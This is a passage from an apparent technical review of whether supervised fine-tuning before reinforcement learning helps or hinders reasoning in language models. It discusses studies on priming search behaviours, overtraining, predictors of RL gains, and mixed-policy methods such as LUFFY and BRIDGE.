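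Both models received the same 250 steps of RL, with four attempts at each problem. The team used PPO for its stability and noticed little difference in performance between algorithms. PPO compares each answer with the prediction of a separately trained model, while GRPO compares it with the group's average. Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen began to write much longer answers and its accuracy climbed. Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

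Gandhi and colleagues traced the difference to four behaviors:

- Verification means checking a result against what the problem requires.
- Backtracking means giving up an approach that isn't working and trying another.
- Subgoal setting means choosing an intermediate result to aim for.
- Backward chaining means reasoning from the target, as in "to reach 75, we need a number divisible by" some factor.

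GPT-4o-mini counted these in the models' answers. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before any RL, and its improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking. Llama showed little of either throughout. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did better than the small Llama but still rarely backtracked.

A correlation between two models proves little, since Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways. So the team used SFT to teach both models the behaviors, a step they call priming, and then repeated the RL. They instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write solutions to 1,200 Countdown games using only certain behaviors, and used 1,000 of these for training. One set of traces had all four behaviors, one had only backtracking, and three paired backtracking with one of the others. After priming on sets with backtracking, both models improved substantially under RL, and Llama matched or exceeded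 the unprimed Qwen.

Three controls help identify what caused the improvement. One used empty traces, and another used meaningless placeholder tokens in traces as long as the real ones. Llama ended at about 30% to 35% after either, roughly where it had ended without priming, so neither SFT as such nor extra length explains the improvement. The third control used traces that showed all four behaviors but ended in wrong answers, and Llama did as well after copying these as after copying correct ones.

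The last result changes the argument for a cold start, because wrong solutions should have been useless if SFT helped by showing the model correct answers. Llama learned a way of searching from them, which then led to correct answers during RL. RL without priming also raised Llama's score to about 30%, so Llama already had some successes to learn from, but it lacked successes that came from searching this way. As Gandhi and colleagues point out, RL can amplify only behaviors that occur in successful attempts, so if a model's correct answers come from lucky first guesses, RL will make it better at first guesses.

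The experiment also bears on the claim that copied reasoning stays rigid. After Llama had copied all four behaviors, RL strengthened verification and backtracking and reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. Those two survived when the priming set had paired them with backtracking alone. RL evidently kept or dropped copied habits according to how useful they were, at least after 1,000 examples. But when Qwen copied empty traces, it stopped exploring the behaviors it had shown before. In this small case, SFT did what the lock-in account predicts, because of what the traces contained.

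The team also prepared Llama for RL by continuing its pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text, selected for the four behaviors. After RL, this version performed about as well as Qwen, while a version trained on similar text without the behaviors improved little. However, this pretraining was close to SFT on a teacher's traces, because Qwen-2.5-32B had rewritten every document as a question, a train of thought and an answer, with instructions to include the behaviors.

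All of this evidence comes from two small models, and the priming experiments used traces about the same game the models then practiced in RL. Counting behaviors by their wording can also mislead. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until one worked. It was still searching, but a count of verification phrases would have made it look as if it was checking less.

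### Traces against finished solutions

Rahman and colleagues ask a related question about RL under "weak supervision", a harder setting with little data or unreliable rewards. They tested three versions. In the first, the model trains on only eight problems. In the second, the reference answer for 70% of the problems is the wrong answer that the model gives most often. In the third, there are no reference answers, and the model earns a reward for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts.

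They first found the same split between model families. On eight mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its highest training reward after 55 steps, and by then it had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, a standard test. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. Llama's reward rose quickly, and almost as fast with wrong labels as with correct ones, which suggests that it was memorizing the eight answers.

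The team then prepared Llama-3.2-3B in different ways before RL. One starting point was the Instruct version, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. The other four combined two choices. The model was either the plain base model or a version whose pretraining the team had continued on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. It then went through SFT on 43,500 mathematics problems, with either long reasoning traces or only the finished solutions as targets. After RL, the results on test problems were as follows:

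| Starting point | Eight problems | 70% wrong labels | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | flat or falling | flat or falling | flat or falling |
| Base, SFT on solutions | flat or falling | flat or falling | flat or falling |
| Base, SFT on traces | modest gain | no meaningful gain | modest gain |
| Continued pretraining, SFT on solutions | no substantial gain | modest gain | no substantial gain |
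| Continued pretraining, SFT on traces | largest gain | largest gain | largest gain |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that SFT on reasoning traces is necessary for learning under weak supervision, and that continued pretraining amplifies its effect. The comparison favors traces, and combining them with continued pretraining performed best in every setting, but "necessary" needs some qualification.

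Every version of Llama went through SFT before RL. The team did not test one without it because the base model did not reliably put its answers in the required form, and the Instruct version had already been through SFT at Meta. The experiment therefore compares only different kinds of SFT. The evidence about starting without SFT comes from the first part of the study, where the Qwen base models learned from eight problems with no SFT by the team, and Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 32.1 points on MATH-500. The finding therefore applies to a model whose pretraining had prepared it poorly for mathematics, and to poor supervision, since Llama improved meaningfully in the first part when it had at least 512 problems with correct labels.

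The Instruct row shows no gain from eight problems, although the same model gained 10.8 points on MATH-500 from eight problems in the earlier runs. Those runs limited answers to 2,048 tokens, while the later ones allowed 8,192. The higher limit may have contributed to the difference, which is a reason to be cautious about interpreting the flat baseline.

"Finished solutions" also include reasoning, not just answers. The team's printed example, a solution to a calculus problem, has five numbered steps but lacks the long preliminary stretch in which the teacher works out what to do. Both kinds of SFT thus showed Llama valid reasoning, but only the traces showed it the process of finding a solution, which is compatible with Gandhi and colleagues' account. However, the traces were also longer, totaling about 1 billion tokens compared with 0.27 billion for the solutions. Rahman and colleagues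 consider this difference negligible next to the 52 billion tokens of continued pretraining. But of the two versions that skipped continued pretraining, the one trained on traces received nearly four times as many fine-tuning tokens.

### Whether faithful traces predict success

Rahman and colleagues explain their results with what they call reasoning faithfulness, which they present as a property of the model before RL. They gave OpenAI's o3 a problem and a model's response, and asked it to score how well the reasoning supported the answer. A response scored 1 if the reasoning would lead to its answer, 0.5 if the reasoning led toward it but had serious gaps, and 0 if the answer did not follow. The score did not depend on whether the answer was correct. They scored 16 responses to each of eight training problems at selected points during RL.

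On the mathematics problems, Llama's correct answers came with supporting reasoning much less often than Qwen's. SFT on traces raised Llama's share, and the version that also had continued pretraining had the highest share of all. The team takes this as evidence that faithful reasoning delays memorization and so leaves more time for real learning.

The evidence for the chain is thinner than that for the effect of the traces. The scores come from checkpoints during RL, when the training under study is already changing the model, so they are an awkward measure of a property that is supposed to come first. SFT on traces also changed many things besides faithfulness, such as the length of answers and how often the model checked its work, and no experiment changed faithfulness alone. In the science problems nearly all models scored high, and on the puzzles Llama and Qwen scored about the same.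 There the team had to use a combined measure, the variety among responses whose reasoning supported the answer, to pick out the model that learned best. (Variety alone pointed the wrong way in mathematics, where Llama's responses were more diverse than Qwen's. This is a warning for anyone who judges readiness for RL by the range of a model's attempts.)

The measure also differs from faithfulness in the sense defined earlier, because the judge is given only the text and not what led the model to its answer. A model that recalls an answer and then writes a sound derivation would score 1, even though it didn't use the derivation to reach the answer. A low score is more informative, because if the reasoning doesn't lead to the answer, the model must have got the answer some other way. Other judges agreed with o3 fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.75 for one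 and 0.65 for another, but the check covered only a small sample of outputs from a single Qwen model.

### A large drop that RL reversed

The argument for lock-in relies heavily on models that get worse after SFT. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (Hwang, Lee and Kang, 2026) reports a drop of similar size, but a very different result after RL. Its method, THINC, trains a model to write one short plan in words and then reason only in Python, running each piece of code and using the output in the next. For SFT, they collected 12,200 such traces from a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B. They then ran RL on problems with checkable answers.

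The 4-billion-parameter version began as Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which was already a reasoning model. With a Python interpreter and a suitable prompt, it averaged 62.9% on five sets of competition problems (62.6% in the paper's results table). Its average fell to 48.1% after SFT, then rose to 78.1% after RL. The 1.7-billion-parameter version went from 30.2% to 18.1% after SFT and 42.8% after RL. Hwang and colleagues say the drop after SFT is "by design", because SFT was meant to teach the format and RL to raise accuracy.

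The two THINC models lost 24% and 40% of their scores after SFT. The vision-language models in *SFT or RL?* lost about 32% on average after SFT on 25,000 examples. One of them finished RL nine points below its untrained score, whereas both THINC models finished more than ten points above theirs. A drop after SFT is therefore poor evidence that a model has become harder to train. It may only mean that the model still handles an unfamiliar format poorly.

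The RL stages differed in ways that could explain the contrast. Hwang and colleagues trained for more than 400 steps, compared with 49 in the earlier study. They used no penalty for drifting from a reference model and, after the first 280 steps, removed problems that the model always solved. They also worked with text and an interpreter, so their models could not lose accuracy by misreading images. We can't tell from the drop alone whether the vision-language models would have recovered under the same treatment.

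The THINC models also went beyond what they had copied. The 4-billion-parameter version outscored its teacher by 13.4 points, measured with the prompt that had produced the traces. Although the team had discarded every trace containing failed code, the model learned to recover from failures. When its first piece of code raised an error, it still reached the right answer 42.9% of the time after SFT alone, and RL raised that by more than 20 points. The copied format remained, with the final answer appearing in the output of some code in 99.2% of cases. A model can therefore keep its teacher's form of reasoning and still improve.

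THINC does not show that SFT was the better choice, because it had no RL-only arm. The closest comparison is ASTER-4B, which another team built from the same starting model with SFT on traces that alternate between words and code. It scored 73.8%. This comparison gives some evidence about which traces to copy, but it does not test how the model would have done with RL and a prompt instead of SFT.

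### What developers do, and what a model needs to copy

Starting with SFT is still the dominant recipe, according to the 2026 survey by Hu and colleagues, but its popularity is weak evidence that RL needs it. Companies also use SFT to get readable answers in the user's language, and it may save computing time by letting them copy what another model found through long RL. DeepSeek adopted an SFT cold start after RL had already worked without one.

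The need for a cold start also depends on what the model lacks. If it fails only because the checker cannot read its answers, it needs to learn a format. R1-Zero learned one from a prompt and a reward for using the tags. A weaker model may need some examples, though these can be short. If the model never solves the problems, easier ones may provide the first successes. There is a case for showing it how to search only when it solves some problems with methods that don't lead to further improvement, as Llama did at Countdown. In that case 1,000 examples were enough, even with wrong answers. The RL that followed limited answers to 1,024 tokens, so the search habits worked within fairly short responses.

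Meeting these needs does not require tens of thousands of long traces from a stronger model. Only Rahman and colleagues' comparison of traces with finished solutions seems to call for them, because SFT on solutions should have taught the format but was not enough. But the traces had both more text and more searching, and either could have made the difference. Training on shortened traces that keep the wrong turns and corrections, with the same number of tokens as in the solutions, could separate the two. In Countdown, at least, length did not explain the difference, since placeholder traces of the same length did not help Llama.

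## The case that the amount and choice of examples decide

Some researchers think much of the disagreement about cold starts arises because a model that needs SFT before it can learn from RL can still get too much of it. In their view, SFT prepares a model for RL up to a point, after which more SFT makes the model harder to improve, even while its score before RL keeps rising. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, list the positions that seem to conflict. In their reading, DeepSeek reports that a cold start is necessary, Meta warns in its Llama 4 report that too much SFT may constrain RL, and *SFT or RL?* shows that RL does better without SFT. All three could be right about their own models if the outcome depends on how many SFT examples a model is trained on and which ones.

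This matters to companies because they often give SFT and RL to separate teams. The SFT team hands over its highest-scoring model and assumes it will also be the best after RL.

### Higher before RL, lower after it

To test that assumption, Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models, using more than a million hours of GPU time. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-base on mathematical traces, then ran GRPO for three passes over the RL problems, with 16 attempts per problem. They scored each model by its average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. They set the penalty for drifting from a reference model to zero, so the penalty cannot have held back the models with more SFT.

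Repeating examples raised the score before RL more reliably than the score after it. Mistral's score before RL kept rising through four passes over the same traces, but its score after RL stopped rising after two. With up to eight passes, it scored higher before RL than with two, but visibly lower afterwards. However, in most of the experiments, two passes over half of the examples gave higher scores than one pass over all of them, both before and after RL, with the same amount of compute.

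Llama's results on MATH-500 show how large the reversal can be. A version trained on varied, unrepeated examples scored 5% lower than one trained on repeated examples after SFT, but 5.94% higher after RL. The runs with repetition sometimes also used a higher learning rate, so repetition may not account for the whole difference.

High scores after SFT can also mislead when the traces are short. Short traces resemble what the student would have written anyway, so it learns them quickly. But models trained on the shortest traces scored well below models trained on a random selection after RL. Kang and colleagues think easy traces do less to prepare a model for difficult reasoning. When they gave Mistral a small number of the shortest traces, its scores before and after RL both fell below those of the same model without SFT. Adding more traces restored both scores, but the score after RL recovered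 more slowly. A little SFT can therefore be worse than none, so advice to use some SFT but not too much is too simple.

Adding more examples raised Mistral's scores both before and after RL. It also raised Qwen3's score before RL substantially, but Qwen3's final score did not change, and repeating the examples lowered it. Qwen3's final score did depend on the choice of traces. SFT on the longest traces raised it, and a mixture of the 10,000 longest and 10,000 shortest produced the best Qwen3 model in the study. The other selections lowered the final score.

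One possible reason is that Qwen3's pretraining had already taught it most of what the traces contain, so RL would have brought out the same skill without SFT. Kang and colleagues did not test this, and it does not explain why the mixture did better than long traces alone.

### Predicting the result of RL

If accuracy after SFT is an unreliable guide, a developer needs another way to choose a model before starting RL, which took up to five days per run in this study. Kang and colleagues propose two methods for making that choice.

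One is the held-out loss, the ordinary SFT loss measured on traces from the same dataset that the model has not trained on. With more passes over the training data, benchmark accuracy kept rising, but the held-out loss eventually rose steeply, meaning the model was getting worse at predicting new traces of the kind it was copying. Models with a high held-out loss then gained less from RL.

The other is pass@64, which they estimated from 256 attempts at each problem. It measures how many problems offer GRPO at least an occasional correct answer to reinforce. (Whether RL does anything beyond concentrating such existing ability is a separate dispute.)

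The team ranked the models by each measure and used Spearman's rank correlation to compare each ranking with the models' ranking after RL. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

| What differed between the models | Model | Accuracy after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
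| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | not usable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | not usable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss can't be used to compare models fine-tuned on different datasets, because some datasets are harder to predict than others and a high loss may only reflect that. Pass@64 doesn't have this problem, but measuring it on long traces takes a lot of compute.

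Held-out loss and pass@64 both rank the models clearly better than accuracy does, although accuracy gives a fair ranking at 0.69 to 0.78. Predicting the final score is harder than predicting the order. For the Mistral models that differed in number of examples and passes, a straight line fitted to accuracy accounted for 29% of the variation in final scores. The figure was 79% for held-out loss and 57% for pass@64, with wide margins of error.

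These comparisons are also smaller than one might expect from a million GPU hours. Each fitted line is based on 10 to 17 fine-tuned models, because the team repeated RL at least four times for every recipe. They reported the best result among the runs and checkpoints, which probably inflates all the final scores somewhat. They left out Qwen3, the model for which SFT mattered least, because its final scores were too close together, so the predictors are supported only by results from two models for which SFT mattered.

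### Two passes and thirty-two

In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the *VideoAuto-R1* team) isolated the effect of SFT length. They took EvoLM-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model pretrained on text that excluded the benchmark problems, and fine-tuned it on 100,000 mathematics examples. They saved one version after two passes through the examples and another after 32, then gave both the same RL. They kept the learning rate constant and turned off weight decay, which normally keeps weights small, so that overtraining could have its full effect.

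| | After 2 passes | After 32 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Entropy | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| MATH-500 accuracy before RL | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| MATH-500 pass@4 before RL | 30.5 | 27.0 |
| Average of eight benchmarks before RL | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Average of eight benchmarks after RL | 17.0 | 14.9 |
| RL gain | 7.9 | 4.9 |

A loss of 0.002 per token means the model typically gave the teacher's next token a probability of 99.8%, so it had practically memorized the examples. Its entropy was below 0.03, the level researchers treat as collapse.

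This is better evidence for lock-in than the vision-language studies, because the two versions started with almost equal scores. The model with 32 passes began 0.9 points ahead and finished 2.1 points behind, so neither initial damage nor a lack of room to improve can explain its smaller gain. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it started 3.6 points ahead and finished 6.4 points behind.

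The result also supports Kang and colleagues' advice. The model with 32 passes had slightly higher accuracy, but the model that turned out better had higher pass@4.

Even so, 32 passes is an extreme amount of SFT, and the overtrained model still learned from RL. In this experiment, lock-in reduced the gain from RL by about 40%, to 4.9 points.

### Why a confident model learns less

Part of the explanation follows from how GRPO works. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains both right and wrong answers is

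1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

At p = 0.5 this probability is about 0.99, so nearly every group gives the model something to learn from. It falls to 0.57 at p = 0.9 and 0.08 at p = 0.99. The formula is symmetrical, so a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts also gets a useful group only 8% of the time. Very low entropy moves the chance of success on each problem towards 0 or 1, so few groups are useful.

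EvoLM-4B fails most of the problems in MATH-500, so the usual danger for this model is that p falls towards 0. The drop in pass@4 from 30.5 to 27.0 fits this, since the overtrained model stopped solving some problems it would otherwise have solved occasionally.

Uninformative groups add nothing to the gradient, the vector the training algorithm uses to change each weight. Near-certain tokens also add little, even in informative groups. If a token has probability q, the derivative of log q with respect to that token's raw score (its logit) is 1 − q, which is 0.5 for a token at 50% and 0.002 for one at 99.8%. An overconfident model should therefore have small gradients during RL.

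Liu and colleagues measured the opposite. The overtrained model had much larger gradients than the other model throughout RL, yet its weights moved less and its reward rose less. They conclude that long SFT left the weights in a sharp region, where a small change in the weights has a large effect on the output, which makes the model hard to optimize.

The optimizer may explain how large gradients can produce little movement. The team used AdamW, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, and also capped the overall gradient size. A large gradient therefore does not by itself produce a large step, and the weights move far only if successive gradients point in similar directions. In a sharp region, the gradients may keep reversing, so the steps cancel out. This explanation is an inference from how AdamW works, but it fits all three measurements. It also suggests that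 filtering out uninformative groups, as DAPO does, would solve only part of the problem.

### Undoing the overtraining

Liu and colleagues then tried to repair the overtrained model before RL, with a method they call Rejuvenation. It begins by averaging the model's weights with those of the base model:

repaired weights = α × overtrained weights + (1 − α) × base weights

They used α = 0.5, which moves every weight halfway back to where it was before SFT.

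The next step resets a small group of neurons all the way to their values in the base model. To choose these neurons, the team compared the overtrained model with the base model on sample text and found the tokens where the two models' entropies differed most. These were mainly logical connectives, not facts or calculations. For each token, the team estimated how much every neuron contributed to the model's confidence and selected the top 1%.

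| Starting point for RL | Mathematics before RL | Mathematics after RL | All eight before RL | All eight after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 10.8 | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes | 11.8 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes, averaged with base | not given | 19.3 | not given | 17.0 |
| 32 passes, averaged and reset | 8.1 | 19.7 | 5.4 | 17.5 |

Averaging accounted for most of the effect. The repaired model was by far the worst before RL but had the highest overall average afterwards. This is another case where a developer relying on the score before RL would have chosen the wrong model.

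The repair shows that overtraining had not permanently removed the model's ability to improve, but it doesn't show that RL alone could have restored it. RL changed the weights far less than SFT had, and the repair relied on a saved copy of the base model, a limitation Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Half of each averaged weight comes from that copy, so the repaired model may learn well because it is close to a model that never lost its plasticity.

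It is also unclear whether the repair is better than stopping SFT earlier. On the five mathematics benchmarks, the repaired model finished at 19.7 and the model with two passes at 20.0. The repaired model's lead in the overall average comes from three multiple-choice tests in science and general knowledge, which the team uses to measure out-of-distribution performance. On GPQA and ARC, where guessing would score about 25%, it scored 12.9% and 26.2% after RL. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, it scored 6.9%. Gains at this level probably came from the model giving a readable answer more often, and are weak evidence of how well its reasoning transfers.

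Liu and colleagues argue that the method is more than a substitute for early stopping, because it also raised the two-pass model's overall average from 17.0 to 17.6. But that model's mathematics score fell from 20.0 to 18.9, and the improvement came from the same three tests.

The researchers repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B on τ-bench, which tests how well a model uses tools to serve simulated customers. They trained the model on retail tasks, and after RL the moderately trained version succeeded on 78.3% of them, the overtrained version on 70.3% and the repaired version on 77.0%. The main effect therefore also appeared in a different kind of task. On airline tasks, which RL did not cover, the overtrained version did best, with 19.9% against 17.5% for the repaired version and 16.1% for the moderately trained one. Overtraining thus hurt the model on the tasks it practiced, with no sign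 of a wider loss.

### When to stop copying

If too much SFT causes the problem, the easiest remedy is to stop earlier, but that requires a way to tell when. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, also find that the checkpoint with the best score is often a poor start for RL. They observe that the model moves away from the base model's behavior even before it overfits in the usual sense. They recommend tracking the diversity of the model's answers instead of its score. Diversity can be measured by entropy or by self-BLEU, which is high when a model's answers share much of their wording. In their mathematics experiments, the checkpoints with the most diverse answers consistently gave the best results after RL.

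Entropy alone would be a risky signal for EvoLM-4B. An even earlier checkpoint that Liu and colleagues saved had the highest entropy of all, 0.281, but its answers were mostly wrong, with an accuracy of only 9.7% on MATH-500 and a pass@4 of 23.4%. Pass@k avoids this problem because it counts variety only when it leads to correct answers.

Held-out loss misses some failures too. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained models on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test. A model could therefore succeed on the test only by doing the arithmetic under the new rule.

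Llama-3.2-11B-Vision learned the answer format by checkpoint 50 of SFT. Its accuracy under the new rule peaked around checkpoint 140 and then declined, while its accuracy under the old rule kept rising and its loss on unseen games kept falling. A developer who watched only that loss would have kept training well past the peak.

Jin and colleagues then ran RL from many different checkpoints, using PPO. RL restored some of the lost skill, but only from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, where the model got between 40% and 80% of games right under the old rule. They attribute these limits to the balance of rewards, since a model that almost always wins or almost always loses gives RL too little contrast. The same idea underlies the calculation for groups of eight, although PPO does not compare answers within a group. By that calculation, however, the lower limit should not be as high as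 40%, because a group is as likely to be useful at p = 0.2 as at p = 0.8. RL also had less to restore at the earliest checkpoints, where little skill had been lost.

The team found a similar pattern in ordinary mathematical training. They fine-tuned two Qwen models on Open-R1, a public collection of traces, and then ran DAPO. They measured out-of-distribution performance by averaging six tests of general knowledge, instruction following, safety and truthfulness.

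| Model | Best point during SFT | End of SFT | After RL | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 | 85% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 46.4 | 42.0 | 43.6 | 36% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that RL mostly restores performance lost during SFT and seldom exceeds the early peak. The average scores support this, but the results differ widely between skills. The 7B model's score for following instructions fell from 61.4 to 52.1 during SFT, and RL raised it only to 52.3. On MMLU-Pro, RL raised the model's score from 65.7 to 71.4, above the 67.1 it had scored at the early peak. The comparison also favors SFT, because the team found the peak by looking at the test scores of many checkpoints, and a developer without those tests would not know where to stop.

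Forgetting and recovery both coincided with changes in the singular vectors of the weight matrices, roughly the directions in which a matrix acts on its input. The singular values, which give the strength of the effect in each direction, barely changed. Jin and colleagues therefore suggest protecting the most important directions during SFT, which would make it less important exactly when SFT stops.

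### Dividing a fixed set of problems

Developers with only one set of problems must decide how to divide it between SFT and RL. Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, tested this with Qwen3-4B and the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset. They fine-tuned the model on DeepSeek-V3.2's answers to some of the problems, used the rest for RL, and raised the share for SFT in steps of 10%. The final score was highest with 30%, or 2,250 problems, and gradually declined beyond that. They think too much SFT made the model explore less.

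The study's design cannot confirm this, because each problem used for SFT was unavailable for RL. With 30% of the problems used for SFT, 5,250 remained for RL, and with 80%, only 1,500 would have remained. The decline could therefore come from too much imitation or too little RL. Using the same RL problems in every run would have separated these two explanations.

The reward was also unusual because the model could earn up to half a point for working through the same steps as the teacher, in the same order, on top of one point for a correct answer. SFT on the teacher's answers trains the model to follow those steps, so it may have been more useful here than it would be before ordinary RL.

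### Choosing what to copy

Several groups keep the SFT stage but change which parts of the examples the model learns from. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a teacher's solution can contain correct steps that the student would be unlikely to take. Training on these steps as heavily as on the others can raise the score after SFT but lead to a worse model after RL.

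*Light-IF* (2025), a paper on teaching models to follow complex instructions, reports that SFT lowers entropy even on examples the model hasn't trained on, and that this hurts later RL. Its method computes the loss on only some of the tokens, favoring those that carry new information. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, blame the SFT target, which treats every token except the teacher's as equally wrong. Yu and colleagues explain in their survey that GIFT raises the probability of the teacher's token while preserving the relative probabilities of the alternatives, so the model can still try them during RL.

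In *Behavior Injection*, Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue that RL works well if the model's success rate on the training problems is informative and if learning from one problem helps with others. To bring this about, they add useful behaviors to the SFT examples. According to Kang and colleagues, these exploratory examples led to a lower score after SFT but a higher one after RL. That matches the Countdown experiments, where Llama benefited from copying a way of searching even when the copied answers were wrong.

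Giving improbable tokens less weight in the loss is not enough to offset too many passes. Liu and colleagues tested this with DFT, which weights each token's loss by the probability the model already gives it. After 32 passes with DFT, then RL, EvoLM-4B scored 15.2, barely above the 14.9 it scored with 32 passes of ordinary SFT and below the 17.0 it scored with two.

### Whether the best amount is zero

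Moderate SFT beat excessive SFT, but Liu and colleagues report no RL-only arm for EvoLM-4B. Without one, the comparison does not show whether two passes of SFT are better than none.

Kang and colleagues also ran RL on models that had not gone through SFT. SFT helped Mistral when there were enough examples. For Qwen3-4B-base, most SFT sets led to a lower final score than RL alone, except the set with the longest traces and the one that mixed long and short traces.

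The SPEAR experiment also includes a model with no SFT, and Qwen3-4B did better with a small amount of SFT than with none. This seems to contradict the results for Qwen3-4B-base, but SPEAR's reward favored copying the teacher. Li, Ji and colleagues also trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small set of additional ones. Five passes with LoRA probably change a model less than five passes of full training would, so their SFT may have been milder than the number of passes suggests.

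Jin and colleagues found that, in the card game, RL without SFT can lower out-of-distribution performance if the model is not yet competent at the task. The best amount of SFT therefore seems to depend on what the model can already do. It may be close to zero for a model as well prepared as Qwen3-4B-base, unless the developer has traces that teach it something new.

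## Whether mixing the two stages works better than running them in order

If SFT harms later learning because the model spends a whole stage copying with no reward to correct it, the obvious remedy is to drop that stage and include the teacher's solutions in RL. Researchers call such methods mixed-policy because they train on text from both the model itself and another source. Many appeared in 2025, and their developers generally reported higher scores than with SFT followed by RL.

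The argument for mixing the stages is that demonstrations can supply correct solutions to problems the model never solves, while the model keeps practicing its own reasoning on other problems. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) estimates the benefit in a simplified model of training. If a model starts out solving a problem with probability p, plain GRPO needs a training time that grows at least in proportion to 1/p. With hints from a reference solution, the time grows no faster than log(1/p), provided that a strong enough hint gives the model a fair chance of solving the problem. When p falls from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, training takes roughly a hundred times as long without hints and twice as long with them.

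### Three ways to blend

Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, describe the best-known blends before testing them against the ordinary sequence.

For each problem, LUFFY adds a teacher's trace to seven answers written by the model, and GRPO scores all eight as one group. If the model's seven answers are all wrong, the trace gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38, so the model moves towards the teacher. If all seven are right, every advantage is zero and the trace has no effect. The model therefore copies the teacher less on each problem as it gets better at solving it.

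LUFFY also limits how strongly the model copies each token. If the model assigns probability π to a teacher's token, LUFFY uses f(π) = π/(π + λ) in the objective. The token's weight in the gradient, before multiplying by the advantage, is then λπ/(π + λ)². With λ = 0.1, this weight is 0.25 for a token at π = 0.1 and about 0.01 for one at π = 0.001. The second weight is about ten times what the token would get if the objective used π itself, but about a hundredth of its weight in SFT.

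ReLIFT alternates between separate RL and SFT updates. During RL, it uses the model's success rates to find problems the model cannot solve. It then fine-tunes the model on a teacher's solutions to those problems and resumes RL. In a run of 500 RL steps, it made 138 SFT updates with 64 examples each. The model therefore imitated about 8,800 traces, compared with 138,000 in three passes over the 46,000 traces in the same dataset.

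Prefix-RFT gives the model the opening of a demonstration and lets it finish the solution. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 70% of the time, it would complete all ten in 2.8% of attempts. If the demonstration supplied the first six steps, the model would complete the remaining four in 24% of attempts. Training then updates the model on the demonstration's opening and the model's ending as one answer.

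SRFT computes both an SFT loss and an RL loss on every batch and uses entropy to weight them. HPT applies SFT to a problem when all the model's attempts fail, and GRPO otherwise.

### When copying works against the reward

Adding demonstrations to RL does not always help. *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method, BRIDGE, with a naive blend that adds the SFT and RL objectives with fixed weights. It trains three models on 8,500 of the harder MATH problems, with traces from DeepSeek-R1, and averages their scores over five mathematics benchmarks.

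| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 20.7 | 26.6 |
| SFT | 27.9 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| RL | 32.2 | 21.8 | 42.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 32.2 | 18.9 | 45.5 |
| Naive blend | 29.4 | 20.0 | 40.1 |
| LUFFY | 32.4 | 21.9 | 44.0 |
| BRIDGE | 36.0 | 24.7 | 49.9 |

The naive blend scored two to three points below RL alone on every model, so imitation still lowered scores even without a separate stage for it. Running SFT and then RL tied with RL alone on one model, beat it on another and scored 2.9 points lower on Llama. Most of that gap was already present after SFT, which had lowered Llama's score by 2.4 points.

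BRIDGE aims to keep only the imitation that raises the reward. It updates the model's main weights with a mixture of the SFT and RL gradients, and a second copy of the weights with the RL gradient alone. The second copy shows how much the model would have gained without demonstrations. BRIDGE then trains a small LoRA adapter, added to the main weights, to widen the gap in reward between the two versions while still fitting the demonstrations. Because the adapter is part of the model, changing it also changes how later demonstrations affect the main weights. Without the adapter's objective, the average score for Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 49.9 to 40.3, about the same as with the naive blend.

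The size of BRIDGE's lead is less certain than the table suggests, because Chen, Han and colleagues scored only one answer per problem and two of the five benchmarks are small. On Qwen3-8B-Base, BRIDGE beat SFT followed by RL by an average of 4.4 points, but 3.5 of those points come from AMC 2023, where it got seven more of the 40 problems right.

Their tests outside mathematics give clearer evidence that a separate SFT stage harms the model. On benchmarks of programming and graduate-level science, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 32.6 before this training. RL on mathematics raised the average to 35.4, while SFT lowered it to 21.2 and RL after SFT brought it back only to 24.8. RL alone and SFT followed by RL had tied in mathematics, so a comparison limited to that subject would have missed the damage. RL added slightly more after SFT (3.6 points) than without it (2.8), which suggests that SFT did lasting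 damage but left the model able to learn.
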